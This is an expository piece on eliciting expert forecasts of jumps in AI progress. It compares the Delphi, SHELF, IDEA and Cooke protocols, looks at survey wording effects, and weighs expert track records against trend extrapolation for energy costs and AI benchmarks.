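Four well-known protocols arrange these steps in different ways.

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous and usually written | Discussion led by a facilitator | Discussion led by a facilitator | None required |
| What each expert states | Varies from study to study | Plausible limits, then a median and quartiles | Lowest value, highest value, best guess and confidence in the range | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles |
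| Revision | One or more further rounds | The group agrees on one distribution | One private second estimate | Usually none |
| Final answer | Median or mean of the last round | The agreed distribution | Average with equal weights | Average weighted by performance on test questions |

The Delphi method collects experts' judgements without requiring them to meet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, used this method to ask 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, there were three anonymous rounds in late 2025, and between rounds the experts saw their peers' reasoning and could change their answers. They judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or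 civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Quoting the 10% without this definition will probably mislead readers, since $100 billion in losses is a much lower threshold than a million deaths.

SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, relies most on discussion. The experts first give their own judgements, then agree on what an impartial observer could reasonably believe after hearing all of them. This produces a single distribution that the group can defend, but a confident speaker can strongly influence it. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), the experts also talk but don't have to agree. If one of them still thinks a jump has a 15% chance when the others think 1%, the disagreement remains visible in the individual answers.

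### Cooke's weights

In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests the experts instead of seeking agreement among them. The experts answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows, as well as the questions of interest. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who do better on the seed questions.

For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into them. Let p be these expected shares and s the shares the analyst actually finds over N seed questions. Then:

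mismatch = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s ÷ p)

calibration score = chance that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × mismatch

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It is 1 when the expert's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies perfectly, and close to 0 when the match is very poor.

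Calibration alone would reward people who give very wide ranges, so Cooke added a second score:

information score = sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p ÷ r)

Here r is the share of the plausible range that each interval covers. The analyst sets this range as the spread of all the experts' answers plus a margin, and averages the score over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, but is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff (0.05 in this example).

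Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, each with a plausible range from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same percentiles for every question.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 20, 40, 70 | 40, 50, 60 | 47, 50, 53 |
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
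| Information score | 0.39 | 1.15 | 2.21 |
| Weight | 70% | 30% | 0% |

Clara's ranges are the narrowest, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them, so Cooke's method gives her a weight of zero. If Anna puts the probability of a jump at 4%, Ben at 1% and Clara at 20%, equal weights give an average of 8.3%, while Cooke's weights give 3.1%.

Ten questions are a small test, though, so one answer to a trivial question can change the result. If one of the two answers above Ben's 95th percentile had fallen just below it, his calibration score would have been 0.31, his weight would have been 58%, and the combined probability would have dropped to 2.3%.

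### Do the weights help?

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies that had used the classical model. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the studies when scored on the same questions used to set the weights. This test favours performance weights, so they also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies.

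The comparison multiplied calibration by information, and the weighted ranges scored higher because they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones. Their calibration on new questions was worse, at about 75% of the equal-weight value. That trade-off may suit an engineer who needs a narrow estimate, but it is risky for someone who wants the chance of an extreme outcome, because the narrower ranges cut off the extremes.

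Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe weren't persuaded, and argued in 2015 that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights help. Grigore and colleagues point out that seed questions are also hard to choose. They describe one medical study whose researchers derived weights from four different seeds, found that the results varied greatly, and went back to equal weights. In another study, weighting by seed questions would have given only two of the 18 experts any influence.

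An analyst can easily write seed questions about ordinary progress, but a good score on them shows little about an expert's judgement of rare jumps. Questions about past jumps would be more relevant, but experts already know the famous ones. Weighting the experts equally is therefore probably safer, perhaps after excluding anyone whose answers to the seed questions are plainly careless.

### Asking about things people can observe

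Statisticians use similar methods to turn an expert's knowledge into a prior. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes parameters that mean something outside the statistical model, such as the weight of a star, from those that have a meaning only within it. Few AI researchers have an opinion about the standard deviation of the logarithm of improvements on the ECI, but most could guess how far the next record will exceed the present one. The analyst can therefore ask about the observable quantity and calculate the parameter from their answers.

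The Forecasting Research Institute asked a question of this kind about METR's time horizon. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) expected this by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Anyone can look up a model's time horizon, so these forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of "transformative" AI, a label people can disagree about.

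To turn answers into a distribution, the analyst picks a family of curves and finds the member that matches the stated percentiles. Suppose an expert expects the next ECI record to be 2 points above the last (her median) and gives it a 10% chance of being more than 6 points above. Steps can't be negative and a few are large, so the analyst assumes that their logarithm follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median:

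standard deviation = ln(6 ÷ 2) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.86

He can check the fit by calculating a figure she hasn't given him. This curve implies a 10% chance that the next step will be smaller than 0.7 points. If she finds that absurd, he needs another curve or she needs to reconsider her answers.

The fitted curve also gives a probability of about 1 in 1,000 for a step of 28 points or more, since the logarithm of 28 is ln(28 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.86, or about 3.1, standard deviations above the median. With seven records a year, the chance of at least one such step in three years is about 2%. But hardly anyone can tell whether their 90th percentile is 6 or 8 points, and if she had said 8 instead of 6, the standard deviation would have been 1.08 and the three-year chance about 14%.

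It is therefore better for the analyst to ask the expert about the tail directly as well. If the expert says that 1 record in 200 would be a step of 28 points or more, the chance of such a step within three years is 10%, and her answers don't fit the first curve. She may believe that most records come from ordinary progress and a few from something else, such as a new training method. In that case, the analyst can fit the curve to ordinary records only and add a separate probability for the others.

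Showing experts their own distribution is a standard safeguard. Grigore and colleagues fitted a curve while each expert watched, and asked whether it matched their beliefs. They also asked the same questions in two formats. Experts built a histogram out of crosses in the first. In the second, they gave a lowest, highest and most likely value, then assigned probabilities to the intervals between them. Five of the seven interviewed preferred the intervals, and one said that format made them think more carefully. The choice of format didn't change the conclusion about which treatment was cost-effective.

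Survey results also depend on fitted curves. Participants in AI Impacts' surveys give three year-probability pairs for each milestone. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst fits a curve to each person's pairs and then combines the curves. Both steps involve judgement, so the headline year depends partly on the analyst's choices.

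### How the interview changes the answer

In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016) compared studies in which experts estimated what nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, bioelectricity and carbon capture would cost in 2030. They collected 19 studies but later dropped three for lack of information. They measured each expert's uncertainty as the gap between the expert's 10th and 90th percentiles, divided by the median.

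Experts interviewed in person gave ranges about 33% wider than those who answered by post or online, after adjusting for technology, type of expert and research budget. The extra width came mainly from lower best-case costs, so the interviewed experts were more open to a breakthrough. Nemet and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the online studies had warned people about overconfidence and shown them graphs of their own answers. They suggest that a good interviewer can get someone to think beyond a first reaction. But the experts were not randomly assigned to a format, and those willing to sit through an interview may have been less certain to begin with.

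A 33% difference in the width of an expert's distribution has a large effect on small probabilities. If an expert's beliefs follow a bell curve and a very low cost lies 2.33 standard deviations below the median, the probability of that cost or lower is 1%. Widening the curve by a third puts the same cost 1.75 standard deviations below the median, which raises the probability to 4%. Interviewing experts in person could therefore quadruple the estimated chance of a breakthrough.

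The choice of experts mattered too. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than people in industry, and Europeans about 12% narrower than Americans, mostly because of the biofuel experts. Larger research budgets lowered the experts' cost estimates for most of the technologies but had no consistent effect on their confidence. Nemet and colleagues would choose people from varied backgrounds, who are likely to know different things, rather than fill a panel with American academics to get wide ranges.

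### Every task or every occupation

A survey by AI Impacts shows how much wording can matter even when the sample is large. One question asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

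The combined forecast from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of occupations by 2116. The next edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, surveyed researchers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. Portfolio reports its dates as 2042 for tasks (HLMI) and 2098 for occupations. The gap between the two dates shrank from 69 years to 56, but there should be no gap.

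Differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns question versions at random. One possible cause is that respondents asked about full automation first answer questions about particular jobs and about an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. Portfolio reports that the survey team is unsure about the size of the gap and thinks that definitions and wording may contribute.

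The gap between the two dates seems too weak a reason to ignore the survey, though critics sometimes treat it as one. The team kept almost all its questions the same, and the date for tasks has moved steadily closer, from 2061 in the 2016 edition to 2042. But an analyst who quotes one of the two dates should mention the other. A smooth forecast can also hide a low response rate. The rate was 10% in the latest edition, although AI Impacts argues from its 2023 data that bias from non-response was small.

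### What researchers expect after human-level AI

The surveys also cover sudden acceleration. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the median answers from the 2016 edition, which were a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty years. The survey gave a tenfold increase as an example.

The respondents also rated how likely an argument for an "intelligence explosion" was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, they would speed up progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

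| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents in 2016 |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the claim was more likely to be wrong than right, but almost three in ten rated it likely or very likely. In the 2022 edition of the survey, the median respondent thought it was about as likely to be right as wrong.

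These aren't probabilities of a discontinuity. The argument is about what could happen, so someone can accept it and still doubt that it will. The 20% is conditional on HLMI. Multiplying it by the 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, the latest estimate, gives about a 10% chance of a dramatic acceleration by 2044 through this route, though the two figures come from surveys eight years apart.

A tenfold acceleration is also a change of slope, and may or may not show up as a jump. On the ECI, it would mean 140 points a year instead of 14. With seven records a year, each would be about 20 points higher than the last, or 18 above the old trend, and the answer to the model question would still be no. With a record every three months, each would be more than 30 points above the old trend, and the answer would be yes. A researcher who expects an intelligence explosion could reasonably give either answer,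 so a panel needs to be given the exact question.

### A 23% chance of what?

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

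A reader objected that nobody had asked the experts for that probability. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. That share differs from the scenario's probability in two ways.

First, the scenario that matches best may still match poorly. If AI does all the research and programming described in the rapid scenario but hasn't cured any cancer, a panellist may still choose "rapid" because "moderate" fits worse. The chance that everything in the rapid scenario comes true could therefore be much lower than 23%.

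A share of votes is also not a probability. Someone who is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%. So would someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first person is sure that "rapid" won't be the majority view.

The institute accepted the criticism. A staff member took the blame for misdescribing the question in the discussion, and the institute rewrote the passage in its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. A survey participant also admitted misreading the question, and thought it might be too confusing to be useful.

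The experts' reasons are perhaps more informative than the percentage. One expert extended METR's time-horizon trend to 2030, concluded that AI would then do software tasks that take people weeks or months, and called that moderate progress. Another thought existing technology could achieve moderate progress, apart from the robots, if companies integrated it properly. The two experts used the same word for very different worlds. Even a well-worded question about the rapid scenario wouldn't give the probability of a jump, since some experts may think the current trend leads to that scenario anyway.

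### Why jumps are especially hard to ask about

Many jumps have small probabilities, and people handle those badly. AI Impacts discusses the worry that respondents unused to probabilities say 5% when they mean something closer to 0.01%. The answer format can also matter a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction, and the median was about 750,000 times lower when they answered as "1 in X", with examples of rare events, than when they answered as a percentage.

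One critic of the panel's scenario question first put the chance of the rapid scenario at less than 1 in 10,000. After comparing it with the chance of being struck by lightning within five years, which they took to be about 1 in 250,000, the critic decided that the scenario was even less likely than that, although nothing about AI had changed. Comparisons with familiar risks may help people tell 1% from 0.01%, but they can also anchor people's estimates. An analyst can ask some experts the question with comparisons and others without, and treat a large gap between their answers as a sign that neither estimate is very informative.

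Experts also get little feedback on these forecasts, whereas weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. Suppose an expert estimates the probability of a jump in ten separate cases. The chance that she sees no jumps is about 90% if the real probability in each case is 1%, and about 74% if it is 3%. She could therefore work for decades without discovering that her estimates of 1% should have been 3%.

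An expert can know a trend well without knowing when it will fail. In superconductivity before 1986, for example, a chemist who knew about unexplored ceramics might have been more useful than the leading specialists for forecasting the jump that followed.

Breaking the event into steps can help. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe how the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did this for nuclear accidents. Its engineers divided a catastrophic failure into smaller events, estimated a probability for each, and combined them. For the ECI question, a panel could start by imagining that the jump has happened and writing down how. It might then estimate:

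- a 30% chance of a new training method as important as reasoning, and a 5% chance that such a method would put a model 28 points ahead of the trend, which together give 1.5%
- a 10% chance of a sudden, very large increase in one company's computing power, and a 2% chance that this would be enough, which give 0.2%
- a 1% chance of a jump by a route that nobody on the panel has thought of.

The total is a little under 3%. Each expert can work on the steps they understand, and the 5% is easier to argue about than the total. But Jackson and colleagues warn that the method assumes people can identify in advance how a system may fail, which is a poor assumption for AI. Expertise helps least with the last item in the list, which makes up more than a third of the total here. Leaving that item out would be worse, since it would then have a probability of zero.

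### Language models as experts

Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions about future events and compared their combined forecasts with those of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, though 31 questions are too few to rule out a fairly large one. The models were also biased towards "yes", giving an average probability above 50% when the true answers were almost evenly split. For an event with a true probability of 1%, an upward bias of even a few percentage points would make the estimate several times too high.

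Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) used a language model for prior elicitation in *AutoElicit*. They asked it how various measurements should relate to an outcome and turned its answers into priors for simple statistical models. These priors often reduced errors when there was little data. For a model that predicts urinary tract infections in people with dementia, the priors saved more than six months of collecting labelled cases. These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to predicting the size of the next jump in AI, which textbooks don't cover the way they cover these medical relationships.

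*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used simulated experts alongside a human Delphi panel to estimate how AI affects the steps of a cyberattack. Agreement between the two groups would be somewhat reassuring, but it wouldn't show that either was right, because nobody knows the true values.

Cooke's seed questions would be a poor test for language models, because the answers may be in their training data. An analyst would need seed questions whose answers became known only after the training data ended. Asking more models also helps less than asking more independent experts, because models trained on much the same text tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging twelve models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent experts.

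Language models may be more useful for testing questions before the experts answer them. An analyst can give a model a draft question many times, in several wordings, and prompt it to explain what the question means. If its explanations repeatedly confuse a share of votes with a probability, some of the experts will probably make the same mistake.

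## How experts and trends have done against outcomes

Researchers have long asked experts to forecast the cost of energy technologies, and some of the forecast dates have now passed. This allows the closest comparison so far between expert judgement and extrapolated trends. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, collected expert forecasts for six energy technologies, made trend forecasts starting from various past years, and checked both against actual costs in 2019.

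The trend forecasts came from models that extended past costs over either time or cumulative installed capacity. The models and the experts each produced a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre with ties to the study.

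Both methods were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost in 2019. Meng and colleagues think this is likely because policies, markets and social forces changed the whole energy sector. A model that extends past trends cannot predict such a change, and most of the experts evidently didn't predict it either.

Six technologies are a small sample. If models and experts were equally good, the models would still be closer on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. This assumes that the six cases are independent, but one climate policy can lower the cost of several technologies at once. If they amount to only three independent cases, the models would be closer on all three by chance one time in eight. Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, stresses that the study covers one period and a set of correlated technologies. The forecasts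 also extended at most ten years ahead, and some of the experts' ranges contained the actual cost. For such reasons, the team does not claim that models are better in general.

The sample may also favour trends because it was limited to technologies with cost records. The study therefore can't show how the two methods compare on emerging technologies, where experts are most needed.

Trend models have also done well in larger tests that did not include expert forecasts. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas by using early data on 62 technologies to predict their later costs. Experience curves gave the best forecasts, and a formula that assumed costs fall by a fixed percentage each year was nearly as accurate.

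### Narrow ranges and cautious experts

Experts often give ranges that are too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021) that retrospective reviews have found many expert forecasts seriously overconfident, with the actual value too often outside the range. Meng and colleagues compared expert and model forecasts of the 2030 costs of ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower.

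Overconfidence is hardest to detect in small probabilities, where it does the most damage. Suppose an expert's beliefs follow a bell curve that is half as wide as it should be. Her 90% ranges will contain only 59% of the outcomes, which an analyst would notice after a few dozen questions. But she will also estimate the probability of an outcome as about 1 in 600,000 when it is really 1 in 100, and that mistake would take far longer to discover.

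Concern for their reputation may also make experts cautious. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper?*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years, although the cost of solar power has fallen that much. Farmer and Lafond's basic model gives solar modules about a 20% chance of a fall that large in the ten years after 2013, so such a prediction would not have been absurd.

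*Clean technology cost projections* reports that many cost projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. Experts have also been too optimistic about new technology. A 2022 tournament asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity and related technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount.

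Assuming faster progress than experts expect would have improved the forecasts for solar power but worsened those for hydrogen, so a forecaster can't correct expert opinion simply by making that assumption.

### Wind power and a change of direction

*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind experts. From 2014 to 2019, the average cost of electricity from onshore wind fell by 28–36%. This fall was larger than the median expert expected even in a low-cost scenario, which was meant to leave only a 10% chance of lower costs.

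Extrapolating the trend would have done no better. Onshore wind costs had historically fallen by 10–20% with each doubling of capacity. Capacity grew by roughly three-quarters of a doubling between 2014 and 2019, so the trend implied a fall of about 8–15%. Costs actually fell at two to four times the historical rate per doubling.

Offshore wind is more relevant to breaks in a trend. Some studies showed its costs rising between 2000 and 2014, so extrapolation would probably have predicted a further rise. The experts correctly predicted a fall, though costs fell much faster than they expected, by 28–49% in five years. This is only one case, and the change was gradual, but it shows that experts can sometimes foresee a change that has not yet appeared in the data.

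The experts were also right that larger turbines would be important for cutting costs, and considered them the main way to do so, but expected them to arrive more slowly than they did. By 2019, 5 years into the 16-year forecast, turbines had already achieved 44–48% of the growth forecast for 2030. The experts were asked to ignore cheap loans and cheaper steel, but these explain only a small part of the error in their cost forecasts.

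The experts who came closest tended to be more optimistic and to give wider ranges. Optimists were almost bound to come closest because costs fell faster than nearly everyone expected, and they might do worst in a period when costs fall more slowly. The link between wider ranges and accuracy is more useful, since it fits the general finding that experts' ranges are too narrow.

Researchers can also avoid asking experts for costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need. Researchers then use data on similar technologies to convert these ratings into a rate of cost reduction. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. These figures are only moderately encouraging,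 because the tests covered just three technologies and wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones. The method also estimates the slope of a trend, not the probability of a jump.

### The AI record

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 have now resolved. Four of these concern AI benchmarks or contests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for secondary-school students). AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the outcomes that occurred.

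| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. If they therefore count as one observation, the evidence favours the experts' forecasts by closer to 2 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios in the last column gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes were independent. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

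The superforecasters built their reputation on geopolitical questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and they remained highly accurate on geopolitical questions for several years. Expecting little change often works well in geopolitics, but this habit may have hurt their accuracy in a field that was moving quickly.

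In their 2021 discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether an AI system would reach Olympiad gold level by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI reached that level in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by at least 2 to 1. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now put the chance that Yudkowsky is the better guide at about 67%. The result is only slight evidence for his view that AI will advance in jumps. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system had already finished one point short of gold, although it took far longer on some problems than the students' rules allow, so the 2025 result was a fairly ordinary step. The forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had mainly misjudged several years of fast progress.

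Forecasts for 2025 were much better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts in one survey were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. They were fairly close on tests of computer use and software repair. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

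Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute then underestimated AI again. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, the median forecast was 14%, but AI models reached 33%. The forecasters also disagreed a lot. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

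### Would extrapolation have done better?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in the 2022 tournament with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, across AI and other topics combined. Individual forecasters failed to beat either algorithm. Taking the median of all the forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend one.

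The algorithms did well partly because of the questions chosen. Many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. "No change" would have been a very poor forecast for AI benchmarks, so the overall result is little guide to performance on those questions.

Other evidence also suggests that AI forecasters departed from trends when they shouldn't have. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates of what drives AI progress. Epoch AI estimated that spending on the largest AI systems was growing by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11%, and the experts 6% to 20%. Over six years, spending would grow 6 to 49 times larger at Epoch AI's rates, but would less than double at the superforecasters' rates. Epoch AI's figures are estimates of a trend, not final outcomes,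 but anyone who expected spending growth to slow so sharply would naturally have expected low benchmark scores as well.

Forecasters in the survey for 2025 may have made a similar mistake. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts described the test as hard and did not extend the existing trend. Epoch AI considers this one of two likely reasons for the error.

LiveCodeBench Pro, by contrast, had almost no usable trend. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark in 2025, the best model without external tools solved 0% of the hard problems. If a model solves none of 50 such problems, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from near zero to about 6%. A later score of 33% would be a rise of 2.0 in log-odds from 6%, but a rise of 4.6 from 0.5%. A forecaster who sees only the zero can't tell these cases apart, so extrapolation offers no clear alternative to the panel's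 14%.

METR's time horizon does have a trend to extrapolate. The panel's median forecast for the best AI model's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. By May a model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The conversion by Ho and colleagues implies that time horizons double every 3.4 to 5 months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would pass 3.4 hours within about three weeks of the May result and reach 8 to 13 hours by December.

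This also conflicts with the forecast of the institute's median expert, who expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. If the trend continues, a model should get there around the end of 2026. The forecasts differ by more than three years, so the result should help show whether experts were right to expect a slowdown. It will be evidence about jumps only if the horizon suddenly moves well above the trend.

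### Rutherford, Fermi and the Wrights

Energy costs and benchmark scores mostly change gradually, so people usually turn to anecdotes for evidence of expert judgement just before a real jump. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard is supposed to have thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and three years later he produced one. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later.

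Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord use these stories to argue that confident denials by experts are unreliable. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, largely agrees with the conclusion but finds the stories weaker evidence for it than they look. Ord mentions some of the complications in footnotes.

Rutherford's dismissal apparently prompted Szilard to look for a way around it, so the timing was not a coincidence. Szilard may also have had the idea somewhat later than the next day. Rutherford may even have played down the prospect on purpose, in which case his statement was not a forecast. One reader of Aird's post argued, however, that if a dismissal can provoke the discovery it rules out, technology is even less predictable than the original story suggests.

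When a colleague asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said 10%, so his forecast may have been perfectly calibrated. The outcome would have been three times as likely if events he called 10% likely really happened 30% of the time, which is only weak evidence that he was overconfident. Saying "remote" was still a serious failure of communication, since most listeners would take it to mean far less than 10%.

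Fermi, the usual example of an expert's failure, may have done better than an extrapolation from the trend. Based on the history of explosives, an analyst in 1940 could reasonably have put the chance of a nuclear-sized jump within five years at 1.5% at most. Fermi's 10% was for a chain reaction, which is only one step towards a bomb. But if he had thought that a chain reaction had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to a bomb by 1945, his forecast for the bomb would have been above 3%, more than twice the analyst's upper limit.

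The evidence about the Wrights comes from a 1908 speech in which Wilbur recalled a private remark from seven years earlier. Aird points out that such a remark is weak evidence about the forecasts experts make in public. There are also long lists of famous people who said heavier-than-air flight was impossible. Aird looked up two quotations from one of these lists and could confirm only one.

People collect such stories by looking for failures, which is a more serious problem than any of these details. They will find a few whether experts are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If experts had publicly dismissed 1,000 possible technologies and been right about 99% of them, there would still be ten failures, more than enough for a book or an essay. The stories prove that a confident denial can be wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

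Some readers of Aird's post thought he had gone too far. One argued that people can always find an excuse for a failed forecast, and doubted that these examples were any worse than the average prediction of the twentieth century. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' investigation, added that selected cases can be informative if they come from a small group. If history contains only about 100 technologies as important as aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of such technologies came as a surprise. This is a reasonable way to get a lower limit, though it counts the public's surprise as well as specialists' errors. Nuclear weapons surprised most people partly because governments developed them in secret.

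### Slow on the trend, right about the jump

A forecaster can be wrong about the slope of a trend and still be right about the chance of a jump. Suppose one forecaster expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by 7 points a year and puts the probability of a two-year jump within the next three years at 5%. Another correctly expects a rise of 14 points a year but considers a jump impossible. If no jump comes, the first forecast will be 21 points too low after three years and the second will look excellent. But if the true probability of a jump was 5%, the first forecaster estimated it better.

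Most of the evidence on experts concerns their estimates of a trend's slope. The wind experts and the AI panel expected slower progress than occurred, but they didn't necessarily underestimate the probability of a break in the trend. Similarly, the success of trend models in ordinary years is little evidence of how well they predict breaks.

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks this century, so it couldn't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to trust. Jumps in technology may be easier to judge than catastrophes, but nobody has shown that people who forecast trends well also forecast jumps well.

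Ordinary scoring would make such skill hard to detect. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If each of ten unrelated technologies has a 3% chance of a jump, most likely none will jump, and a forecaster who always says 0% will then score better than one who correctly says 3%. Even with 100 technologies, the first forecaster would score better about 20% of the time.

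A logarithmic score properly punishes forecasters who call an event impossible, because it gives them an infinite penalty if the event happens. But no scoring rule can make up for too few cases. If one forecaster always says 1% and another always says 3%, a researcher would need roughly 230 to 330 independent technologies, on average, to get 20-to-1 evidence for the right one, depending on which one is right.

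A fair test would start with several hundred technologies drawn from a general list before anyone knew which would jump. The organiser would fix each metric, threshold and closing date, as in the model question about the ECI. Experts would give the expected slope and the probability of a jump separately, so that an error in one would not count as an error in the other. Trend forecasters would have to state their probability of a jump in advance, including the shape of the tail and any added hazard rate. Technologies that share a cause, such as several kinds of AI benchmark, would count as one case or nearly so.

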